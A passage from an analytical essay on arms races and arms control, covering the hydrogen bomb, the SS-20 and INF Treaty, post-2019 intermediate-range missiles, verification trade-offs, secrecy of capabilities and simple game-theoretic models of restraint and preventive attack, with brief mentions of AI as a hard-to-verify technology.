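| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first true superbomb, equivalent to about 10 million tonnes of TNT but far too bulky to use as a weapon |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | A bomb with some fusion fuel, equivalent to about 400,000 tonnes |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", equivalent to about 15 million tonnes, from a design that could become a usable weapon |
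| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first Soviet superbomb, equivalent to about 1.6 million tonnes |

At the time, many people took the August 1953 explosion as proof that the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later showed that the device used a different and much less powerful design. Holloway's *Soviet Thermonuclear Development* accepts this and argues that it matters for understanding the competition, because it means the Soviet Union was about three years behind the United States.

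York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, used that gap to argue that the United States could safely have waited. He imagined an unfavourable case for the United States, in which it held back while the Soviet programme went ahead exactly as it did. American instruments would have detected the Soviet test of August 1953, and the United States would then have started its own programme. At the speed of the real one, it would have exploded "Mike" in April 1956, about five months after the Soviet superbomb. York thought it would probably have been quicker, since the programme would have had more political support and better science to draw on. Meanwhile, the United States would have had well over a thousand atomic bombs, including a type more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953.

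York's case shows that American restraint would have been fairly safe, but not that the Soviet Union would have done the same. Soviet leaders had ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, 19 months before Truman's announcement, and an article in The New York Review of Books found no evidence that they hesitated. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov was a young physicist at the time, however, and could only infer what Stalin thought.

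Truman's decision may still have affected the Soviet timetable. Less than four weeks after his announcement, the Soviet government ordered its designers to have a hydrogen bomb ready by 1954. It is hard to tell whether this was a reaction, because the project was already moving towards that stage. "Mike" probably had a larger effect, since it proved that a superbomb was possible. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes the physicist Hans Bethe as judging that the secrets the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow would only have led Soviet designers to repeat the failure of the early American design. Some writers have suggested that the designers learned more from the fallout of "Mike", but Soviet weapons scientists later said they had learned nothing useful from their samples. They found the successful design in early 1954, when they already knew the United States had exploded something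 far larger than their own bomb.

The best opportunity for mutual restraint was therefore probably an agreement not to test, made before November 1952. A State Department panel, also chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended in 1952 that the United States postpone the "Mike" test, but the government went ahead. Stalin would probably have refused such an agreement, but nobody had offered him one, so we can't be sure. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, also asks whether Cold War tension caused the arms race, rather than the reverse. To the extent that it did, giving up one weapon would have done little to slow the race.

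Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb in November 1957, although it was an American ally. Its leaders had decided in 1954 that they needed the weapon to remain a world power. A country may copy a capability for status, without feeling threatened by the country that had it first.

### The SS-20 and NATO's two-part answer

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three nuclear warheads and could reach any capital in Western Europe. Soviet officials described it as a replacement for missiles in place since around 1960. West European governments saw a more accurate weapon that was much harder to destroy. They also worried that the United States might not risk its own cities to answer an attack limited to Europe.

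NATO decided on its response on 12 December 1979. From 1983, the United States would station 572 missiles in Western Europe, 108 of them Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. In the meantime it would offer to negotiate limits on such weapons for both sides. The Pershing II was not entirely a response to the SS-20. The US Army had begun work on it earlier as a more accurate version of a missile it already had in West Germany, but planners then greatly increased its range so it could reach Soviet territory.

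NATO's threat to deploy missiles brought Soviet offers before any arrived. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut SS-20s in Europe to 162, his count of British and French missiles, if NATO cancelled its plan. President Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both sides give up these missiles completely. Moscow had refused because it would have had to destroy hundreds of existing missiles in exchange for NATO cancelling a planned deployment.

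Deployment made things worse at first. The West German parliament approved it on 22 November 1983, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in Geneva. Andropov then ended the Soviet freeze on new SS-20s in Europe, ordered shorter-range nuclear missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and promised to move missile submarines closer to the American coast. An observer at the end of 1984 would reasonably have called NATO's decision a failure.

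Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. On 8 December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each had inspectors on the other's territory.

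Gorbachev agreed to give up more than two missiles for every American one, partly because the two sides' missiles posed different threats. The SS-20 could not reach most of the United States, but a Pershing II launched from West Germany could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. Removing both ended a danger to the Soviet homeland, while the United States gave up weapons that mainly protected its allies. Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. His predecessors had faced the same missiles for over a year without agreeing to remove the SS-20s. NATO's deployment gave the two sides something to trade, but a different Soviet leader might not have accepted the deal.

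### When matching leads to a trade

| Weapon | Could the rival afford to match it? | Was the rival already working on it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | Only for a few years | It was building battleships, but of an older type | Germany fell behind and put its army first |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes | Yes, since 1948 at the latest | Both sides kept the weapon |
| SS-20 | Yes | Partly, with a shorter-range missile | Both sides scrapped their missiles |

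Tirpitz had intended his fleet as a bargaining chip too. In February 1912 the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek an agreement. Germany offered to accept British naval superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in a war that Germany had not started. The British government refused. Britain was already winning the naval race, so it had little reason to make concessions to get Germany to stop building, and neutrality could have left Germany free to defeat France.

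The British government might have conceded more if it had been unable to afford its naval lead, which suggests that each side's ability to pay matters. The Soviet Union in the 1980s could match NATO missile for missile, but building more SS-20s would not have removed the Pershing IIs or made it any safer. Short of war, it could remove that threat only through a treaty.

The hydrogen bomb was harder to bargain away, because each side wanted it to deter the other from using its own, and a country that gave up its last one would have had to trust that its rival had hidden none. The SS-20 and the Pershing II did not pose that problem, because both governments kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. Cheating on the INF Treaty would have given one side an advantage, but not a decisive one.

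With only three cases, other differences could explain the outcomes. NATO said from the beginning that it was willing to trade, whereas Tirpitz used his influence over the Kaiser to block agreements that his civilian colleagues wanted. The INF Treaty also came at the end of the Cold War, when many other disputes became easier to settle.

### Ground-launched missiles since 2019

The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019. For five years it had accused Russia of testing and then deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States was also concerned about China, which had never joined the treaty. The Irish Examiner's *How dangerous is the new US-Russia missile race?* cites a 2023 Pentagon estimate that China had about 2,800 missiles with ranges between 300 and 5,500 kilometres. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise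 missile that the treaty would have banned, so both sides had evidently prepared for the treaty's end.

New deployments followed slowly. In April 2024 the United States took a launcher for such missiles to an exercise in the Philippines. On 28 June President Putin said Russia would resume production of short- and intermediate-range missiles, and on 10 July the United States said it would start stationing Tomahawk cruise missiles and other long-range weapons in Germany in 2026. These announcements came too close together for either to have caused the other side's programme. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, describes it as probably the first two stages of an existing intercontinental missile with a new payload of up to six warheads. Soviet engineers had made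 the SS-20 from an intercontinental missile in a similar way. A state that already has longer-range missiles can therefore quickly match a rival's shorter-range ones.

Russia's defence ministry said on 30 December 2025 that the Oreshnik missile had entered service in Belarus, where President Lukashenko expected up to ten systems, according to GZH's *Rússia diz que mísseis Oreshnik, com capacidade nuclear, entraram em serviço ativo* (2025). With a range of around 3,500 kilometres, the missile could reach nearly all of Europe from Belarus.

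In May 2026 the United States effectively cancelled its own missile deployment in Germany, according to Defense News' *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown* (2026). The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Striking reversal* describes the wider withdrawal as punishment for Chancellor Friedrich Merz's criticism of American policy on Iran. Washington asked Russia for nothing in return, and Russia does not appear to have offered anything. In September Ukraine's military intelligence chief said that a Russian brigade with Oreshnik missiles was in Belarus, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*. The episode is weak evidence about how Russia would respond to restraint, because the cancellation was not an offer and Germany was still trying to obtain similar missiles.

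Deutschlandfunk's *Stationierung in Deutschland* (2026) reports Merz's account that in July 2026, two months after cancelling its own deployment, the United States agreed to sell Germany Tomahawks to station on German soil. Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026) describes internal documents that put the first delivery at 2031 instead of 2029. The longer-range missiles that six European countries are developing together may not be ready until the mid-2030s.

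NATO therefore has few missiles of this kind in Europe to trade for the Oreshniks, and a trade would be harder to arrange than in 1987 even if NATO had more. Andrey Baklitskiy, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, told the Irish Examiner that the United States could not return to the old ban even if Russia agreed, because it needs such missiles to match China's. If China joined a ban, it would have to give up about 2,800 missiles, while the United States has only begun to deploy its own in Asia.

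## Why it matters what a rival can see and check

A rival responds to what it knows or suspects about a capability, which may be very different from what exists. It may build weapons to counter a threat that isn't there, or fail to respond to a real deployment it doesn't know about. Some capabilities are hard to verify. The INF Treaty, for example, covered missiles small enough to move around at night, so neither side could rely on satellites alone to check that the other had given them up.

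### Late detection and false alarms

The threshold of 0.5 for w, the weight a state gives to the next round of the repeated game, assumed that its rival finds out about a breach after one round and then retaliates for ever. If the breach goes unseen for n rounds, the state scores 5 points in each of them and 1 in every later round, which is worth (5 − 4wⁿ)/(1 − w) in total. Restraint is still worth 3/(1 − w), so it is at least as good when

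wⁿ ≥ 0.5

If the rival takes three rounds to find out, w must be at least 0.79. If it takes ten, w must be at least 0.93.

Inspections can deter cheating even though, in practice, inspectors have only some chance of finding a breach in any given round. If that chance is p, the condition becomes w ≥ 1/(1 + p). With a one-in-three chance, inspectors take three rounds on average to find a breach, and the state holds back if w is at least 0.75.

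The faster a state could profit from cheating, the more a delay in detecting it matters. A battleship took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one long before it was finished. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could therefore do without inspections. The same governments failed to limit military aircraft, partly because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military production.

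False alarms cause the opposite problem, because a state that may be punished even when it complies gains less from complying. Let f be the chance of a false alarm in a round when the state has kept to the limit. The condition is then w ≥ 1/(1 + p − 2f). Suppose one monitoring system catches half of all breaches and gives a false alarm 2 per cent of the time. It deters any state whose w is at least 0.68. A second system that catches 70 per cent of breaches but gives a false alarm 15 per cent of the time deters only states whose w is at least 0.71. Under permanent retaliation, restraint between two honest states would last 50 rounds on average with the first system and fewer than seven with the second.

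### Existence, quantity, performance and use

A rival may not know whether a capability exists, how much of it there is, how well it works, or what its owner intends to do with it. Knowing one of these does not settle the others. For example, American satellites located the Soviet missile sites near Tallinn, but analysts disagreed for years about what the missiles could hit.

The US Space Shuttle was no secret, and there were only a few of them. Soviet officials still feared that a shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow or attack their satellites, according to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which began in 1978, Soviet negotiators often asked to include the shuttle. The Americans replied that they would never use it that way, but they could not find a way to prove it. More photographs would not have helped, because a spacecraft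 that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

### The missile gap

The missile gap was a false alarm about the number of Soviet missiles. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in 1957, American intelligence agencies had to estimate how many it would deploy, but they could see very little of the country.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers expected in mid-1961 |
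|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| Later in 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |

The agencies' separate figures come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (May 1961). The figures differed more for later dates. For mid-1963 the Army and Navy expected 200 launchers, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700.

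Evidence against the high figures appeared early. In April 1960, a group of analysts reported that they could find only one operational ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam, according to a declassified history released by the Department of Defense. That contradicted the official estimate, but failing to find other sites did not prove that there were none. The first successful CORONA spy satellite, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, only a mission in late 1961 definitively proved that there were no ICBMs in the unexplored parts of Siberia. The September 1961 estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), announced a "sharp downward revision" based on new information.

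As long as estimates varied widely, politicians could choose one that suited them. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* cites later studies which found that Air Force projections were consistently the highest and that Kennedy, who campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, "chose to believe" them.

The American build-up continued after the estimate fell. Deborah Shapley's *Promise and Power*, a biography of McNamara, describes 1961 to 1964 as the largest peacetime build-up in the country's history, with the defence budget rising from $41 billion to $49 billion. That budget paid for much more than missiles, but the United States went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, argued that the planned missile force was too large because it rested on an exaggerated estimate, but he had "limited effect", according to a history excerpted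 by Weapons and Warfare.

If fear of Soviet missiles had been the only reason for the programme, the new estimate should have led to sharp cuts. The Air Force had its own reasons to want more missiles. Its Strategic Air Command was pressing for 10,000 Minutemen, according to John Gresham, so 1,000 could seem moderate by comparison. Minuteman had also begun before Kennedy became president. The false alarm probably made the early build-up faster and easier to justify, but by late 1961 the programme had enough other support to survive without it.

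Kaysen also worried that the American force would encourage a Soviet build-up. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concludes that estimates in the 1960s understated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. If the Soviet Union built its missiles for that purpose, the United States helped provoke a real build-up by arming partly against missiles that did not exist. The Soviet Union would surely have built more ICBMs anyway, though perhaps not as many or as soon.

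### Soviet biological weapons after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat did much of the work. It was officially a civilian research organisation, and it did make some ordinary medical products.

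In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory and said so publicly the following year. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax infects livestock, and some American scientists found this explanation plausible. Western governments got firm evidence of the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in its Biopreparat network, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

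The United States could not prove its own compliance either. It had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but defensive research uses many of the same germs and laboratories. Former Soviet officials later said they had assumed the American programme continued in secret. They had an obvious interest in saying this, but the convention gave them no way to check whether it had ended.

The Soviet breach did not lead the United States to resume making biological weapons. One likely reason was lack of proof, since a government that cannot prove a breach will struggle to justify committing one itself. Another was probably that the United States had less need to match a Soviet programme because it could deter attacks with nuclear weapons, which was partly why President Nixon had given up biological ones.

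Inspections would have been hard to design. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain valuable trade secrets. But the article also attributes the failure of later verification talks to ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls and defensive research.

### How inspections can endanger the inspected

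Coe and Vaynman argue that states reject arms control partly because inspectors who can detect cheating also learn things that would help in an attack. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, they argue, because a state that wants an agreement can let in enough inspectors to make cheating visible. An agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own forces.

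A simplified example shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a state has a w of 0.8. By the formula above, inspectors need at least a 25 per cent chance per round of catching it if it cheats. Without inspections, restraint is worth 3 points a round to the inspecting state and an attack averages 2. Each 10 percentage points of detection also gives the inspecting state information that raises the value of an attack by 0.2 points. At 50 per cent, attacking is worth as much as restraint, so both sides can accept any level of inspection from 25 to 50 per cent.

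Now suppose that the inspected state keeps other military secrets alongside the weapons, so that each 10-percentage-point increase in the strictness of inspections adds 0.5 to the value of attacking. Attacking becomes as good as restraint at 20 per cent. Any inspections strict enough to deter cheating would then make attacking the better choice, so the two states could not make a deal.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also guarded Saddam. The CIA was supporting attempts to overthrow him and had placed its own people in inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam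 and his officials discuss whether giving inspectors what they asked for would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. This conclusion depends on their view that Washington wanted to remove Saddam largely because of the weapons. If it also had other reasons, proof that he had disarmed might not have prevented the war.

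The INF negotiations show that better inspection methods can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed placing a sensor at the exit of a missile factory to detect banned missiles without revealing the details of others. Soviet leaders came to accept inspections after concluding that their generals opposed them mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

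Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War) account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very expensive rivalries, but the figure doesn't show how much of the money a better inspection system would have saved.

### Missile silos and space launchers

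Vaynman and Volpe consider two properties that could make this trade-off worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability determines how closely a rival has to look to tell military from civilian activity. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space launchers within a decade. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile numbers. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space facilities, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space and missile programmes, so the United States demanded inspections of both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its ICBMs in hardened underground silos, while its space launchers had become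 larger and still flew from well-known sites with extensive equipment above ground. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit ICBMs.

Coe and Vaynman explain the same change by better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the distinction to physical differences between the rockets, not to better cameras. Both changes happened in the same few years and each made the other more useful, so this case alone cannot show which mattered more.

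Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can often accept | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology after 1970. Agreements almost always fail |

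Nuclear technology shows why the number of uses matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. But inspectors at the plant learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, which makes their presence easier to tolerate.

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of many uses and poor distinguishability a "dead zone" for arms control. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) places AI there too. Among their five cases, the only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no way to detect the Soviet programme. Five cases are few, and states may also refuse to limit a widely used technology simply because it is valuable. Politics can matter as much as technology. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*,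 Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

A state that deploys a technology in the dead zone may provoke a reaction even if it holds back from military uses. It could be unable to prove its restraint, which would leave its rivals to plan for what the technology could do.

### When states hide a capability and when they show it

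A state can avoid provoking its rivals by keeping a deployment secret, at least until they discover it, but a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet told anyone about it.

They are concerned with capabilities that may stop working once a rival knows about them, such as a cyber weapon that exploits a software flaw. They suggest that governments consider whether other capabilities could do the same job, and how easily the rival could fix its weakness. The best candidate for secrecy is a unique capability with an easy countermeasure. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command systems. Washington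 apparently didn't tell Moscow about it because the Soviet Union could have repaired the weakness cheaply.

In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications.

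American anti-submarine warfare is Green and Long's main historical case. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, then revealed it to the Soviet Union. In an interview for International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long says the Soviet navy responded by building missiles with much longer ranges and keeping its submarines near home, where it could protect them. By the 1980s the Americans had regained much of their advantage, and this time their admirals discussed it openly in Congress. They believed the Soviet Union would find it very hard to build quieter submarines and wanted to discourage it from trying.

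This looks like a clear case of discovery provoking a response, though some of the move towards home waters might have happened without Walker. Holmes (2020) argues in *Article Review 145* that longer-range missiles also let the Soviet navy follow its long-standing preference for defence.

Holmes also objects that a government can partly reveal a weapon, showing what it does while hiding how it works. Green and Long describe such a case themselves. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were effective, while apparently feeding it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat the aircraft. Holmes adds that secrecy can also keep forces from practising with a weapon in realistic conditions, so they may use it badly.

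Secrecy about intelligence can also prolong false alarms. The National Park Service says that the Eisenhower administration could not publicly refute the missile gap without revealing what its spy planes could see. The administration's evidence was less conclusive than this suggests, since proof about Siberia came only after Eisenhower had left office. As president, Kennedy worried that Moscow might believe his campaign claims of American weakness. According to Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Kennedy had a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, give a speech describing the strength of American nuclear forces.

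Long thinks that revealing a secret capability is more useful in a lengthy peacetime rivalry than in a crisis. A rival that backs down in a crisis can repair its weakness and return to the dispute two years later, unless the first state has secured a lasting gain.

Sometimes a government reveals a capability because it wants to provoke a response. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken describes how a state can lead its competitors to waste money on defences against a weapon they only partly understand. This works only if the countermeasures are expensive. Reagan's public promotion of SDI led Soviet engineers to plan countermeasures, but most of them were cheap.

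## When the stakes are high enough to strike first

A rival with a great deal to lose and no cheap countermeasure may decide to destroy a threatening capability before it is ready. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had cheap countermeasures to SDI and could wait. Higher stakes make such an attack more likely because they weaken the threat of later punishment and make waiting more dangerous.

### When punishment comes too late

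In the repeated game, a state scores 5 for breaching a limit alone, and it keeps to the limit if it gives the next round a weight of at least 0.5. If the reward for breaching alone rises to 20 and the other scores stay the same, the weight must be at least (20 − 3)/(20 − 1), or about 0.89. A state that gives the next round a weight of 0.7 would therefore keep to the limit when the reward is 5 but breach it when the reward is 20.

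Now suppose that a breach wins permanently, so the state that breaches scores 5 in every round from then on and its rival cannot prevent it. Breaching is then worth 5/(1 − w) and restraint 3/(1 − w), so breaching is better whatever the value of w. A more patient state has more reason to breach, because it cares more about the later rounds in which it benefits from having won, whereas patience usually supports restraint.

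James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Tit for tat can't keep the peace between them, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

States are harder to eliminate, so for them the cost of war matters too. Suppose that a state wins 60 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 40 per cent if its rival does. In Fearon's model, peace can hold only if the two sides' combined costs of war are at least 20 per cent of the value of what is in dispute. He doubts that the advantage of striking first has caused many wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

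### Why a rival may attack even when it knows the facts

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because each side hides its strength or resolve. Fearon showed that they can also fail when neither side hides anything, because of the commitment problem, which is that a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain later.

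Suppose two states are dividing the income from a disputed province, worth 100 a year. The rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 70 per cent chance from next year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the income. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 70 per cent of the remaining 80, or 56 a year. If it waits, the rising state will be able to get 56 a year by fighting and will accept no less, which leaves 44 for the declining state. Even if the rising state offers the full 100 this year, the declining state gets 44 more this year than if it attacked but 12 less in every later year, so by the fourth later year it is worse off for having waited.

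Both states would prefer a permanent settlement that gave the declining state 65 a year and the rising state 35, since a war now would give them 56 and 24. But next year the rising state could get 56 by fighting, so its promise to accept 35 is not credible. The declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it is sure its rival will never attack. Unlike the security dilemma, this problem does not depend on doubts about a rival's intentions.

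The shift in power has to be large and fast. If the rising state's chance of winning increased only to 50 per cent, the declining state could expect 60 a year by waiting, more than it would get by fighting. Robert Powell (2006) gives a general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem*. If both states are patient, the declining one attacks when D(1 − d) > d, where D is the rise in its rival's chance of winning and d is the share of the value that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the value, D must be more than 0.25. Powell adds that a state may have a separate motive to attack if deterring a rival for ever would use up more resources than a war to remove the threat.

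A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. European powers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often let their rivals take some territory when they gained territory themselves. This works less well if the source of strength is knowledge, which a state cannot give up. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence.

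Fearon thinks that fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914 but did not cause the war by itself. Power often shifts without a war. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Shifts in power may also often pass peacefully because leaders do not know how fast power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* adds this uncertainty to the standard model and finds that the model without it predicts too many wars.

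### A simple condition for a preventive attack

Whether a particular attack is worthwhile depends on roughly four things. Let q be the attacker's belief, as a probability, that the threat is real. Let s be the chance that the strike works, L the loss that a successful strike would avoid, and c the cost of attacking. An attack pays if

q × s × L > c

| Situation (invented numbers) | How sure the attacker must be that the threat is real |
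|---|---|
| L = 50, s = 0.5, c = 15 | More than 60% |
| The loss doubles to 100 | More than 30% |
| The chance of success falls to 0.35 | More than 86% |
| The cost doubles to 30 | Attack never pays |

A state can therefore attack on weaker evidence when the stakes are high. But an attack with almost no chance of success is not worth making, however high the stakes.

The formula compares attacking with doing nothing, but a state can usually also negotiate, impose sanctions or rely on deterrence. *Hedging for Better Bets* models one such alternative, limited containment of a rival by a declining state. A hostile rival then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions, often good enough to make war unnecessary.

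A strike may also only delay the threat, in which case L should include only the losses avoided during the delay. Or it may create a threat that did not exist. Suppose q is 0.7 and the other numbers are those in the first row of the table. The benefit of attacking is 17.5, which is more than the cost of 15. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that bombing a harmless country would make it build the weapon, the attacker must subtract 0.3 × 0.2 × 50, or 3. The benefit falls to 14.5, which is less than the cost.

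The values also change as a programme advances. Early on, a state might be only 50 per cent sure of the threat but have an 80 per cent chance of destroying a single unfinished plant. That gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 50 = 20, which is more than the 15 needed to justify an attack. Later it might be 90 per cent sure but have only a 30 per cent chance of destroying a dispersed programme, which gives 13.5, too little to justify one. A state that waits for good evidence may therefore no longer have a high enough chance of success to justify attacking.

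The most serious omission is the target's choice of whether to create the threat. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro study states that gain power by investing in weapons, which they think is how most large and rapid shifts in power happen. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If they cannot, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

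With the numbers in the table, a rival that could see everything would attack any state that was building, since 1 × 0.5 × 50 is more than 15, so no state would build. If the rival could see nothing, neither side could settle on a fixed choice, because a state sure to be left alone would build and a rival sure that it was building would attack. In a simple game of this kind, the target builds just often enough to make the rival indifferent between attacking and waiting, which here means 60 per cent of the time. If the loss doubles to 100, the target builds only 30 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of the rival's attacks then hit a state that was not building. Higher stakes in this game therefore make secret programmes rarer but cause a larger share of attacks to be mistaken.

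### Three attacks that the United States decided against

From 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its officials knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them. The government never came close to attacking, although Powell's condition might seem to predict war and a few officers and public figures called for one. An attack would probably not have worked. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee led by General Hubert Harmon reported that the planned atomic offensive would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. American intelligence also thought the Soviet Union would most likely get its first bomb in 1953, so there seemed to be time.

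NSC-68, a major policy review in 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. Since the attack also looked impractical, this case can't show whether moral objections alone would have prevented it.

In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by agents from Taiwan among the options. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he had an envoy sound out Khrushchev about joint action, without success. But State Department planners concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance much. In September 1964, a month before China's first test, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an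 unprovoked attack.

Kennedy and the planners disagreed mainly about the size of L. It was also doubtful that a strike would succeed, because American analysts did not know the programme as well as an attacker would need to. They had expected the test to come later because they underestimated how soon China would have enough enriched uranium.

In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the threat was certain because an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev was installing them secretly, partly to offset the American lead in long-range missiles, and had hoped to reveal them once they were in place, as in Debs and Monteiro's account of a fait accompli. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike. But McNamara thought the missiles hardly changed the military balance, and General Maxwell Taylor said an air strike could destroy at most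 90 per cent of the known missiles.

Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, an option that the formula leaves out. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. An attack would have been much more dangerous than Kennedy knew, because about 42,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and they had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. Even a careful calculation with the formula would therefore have used the wrong value for c.

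### Attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941

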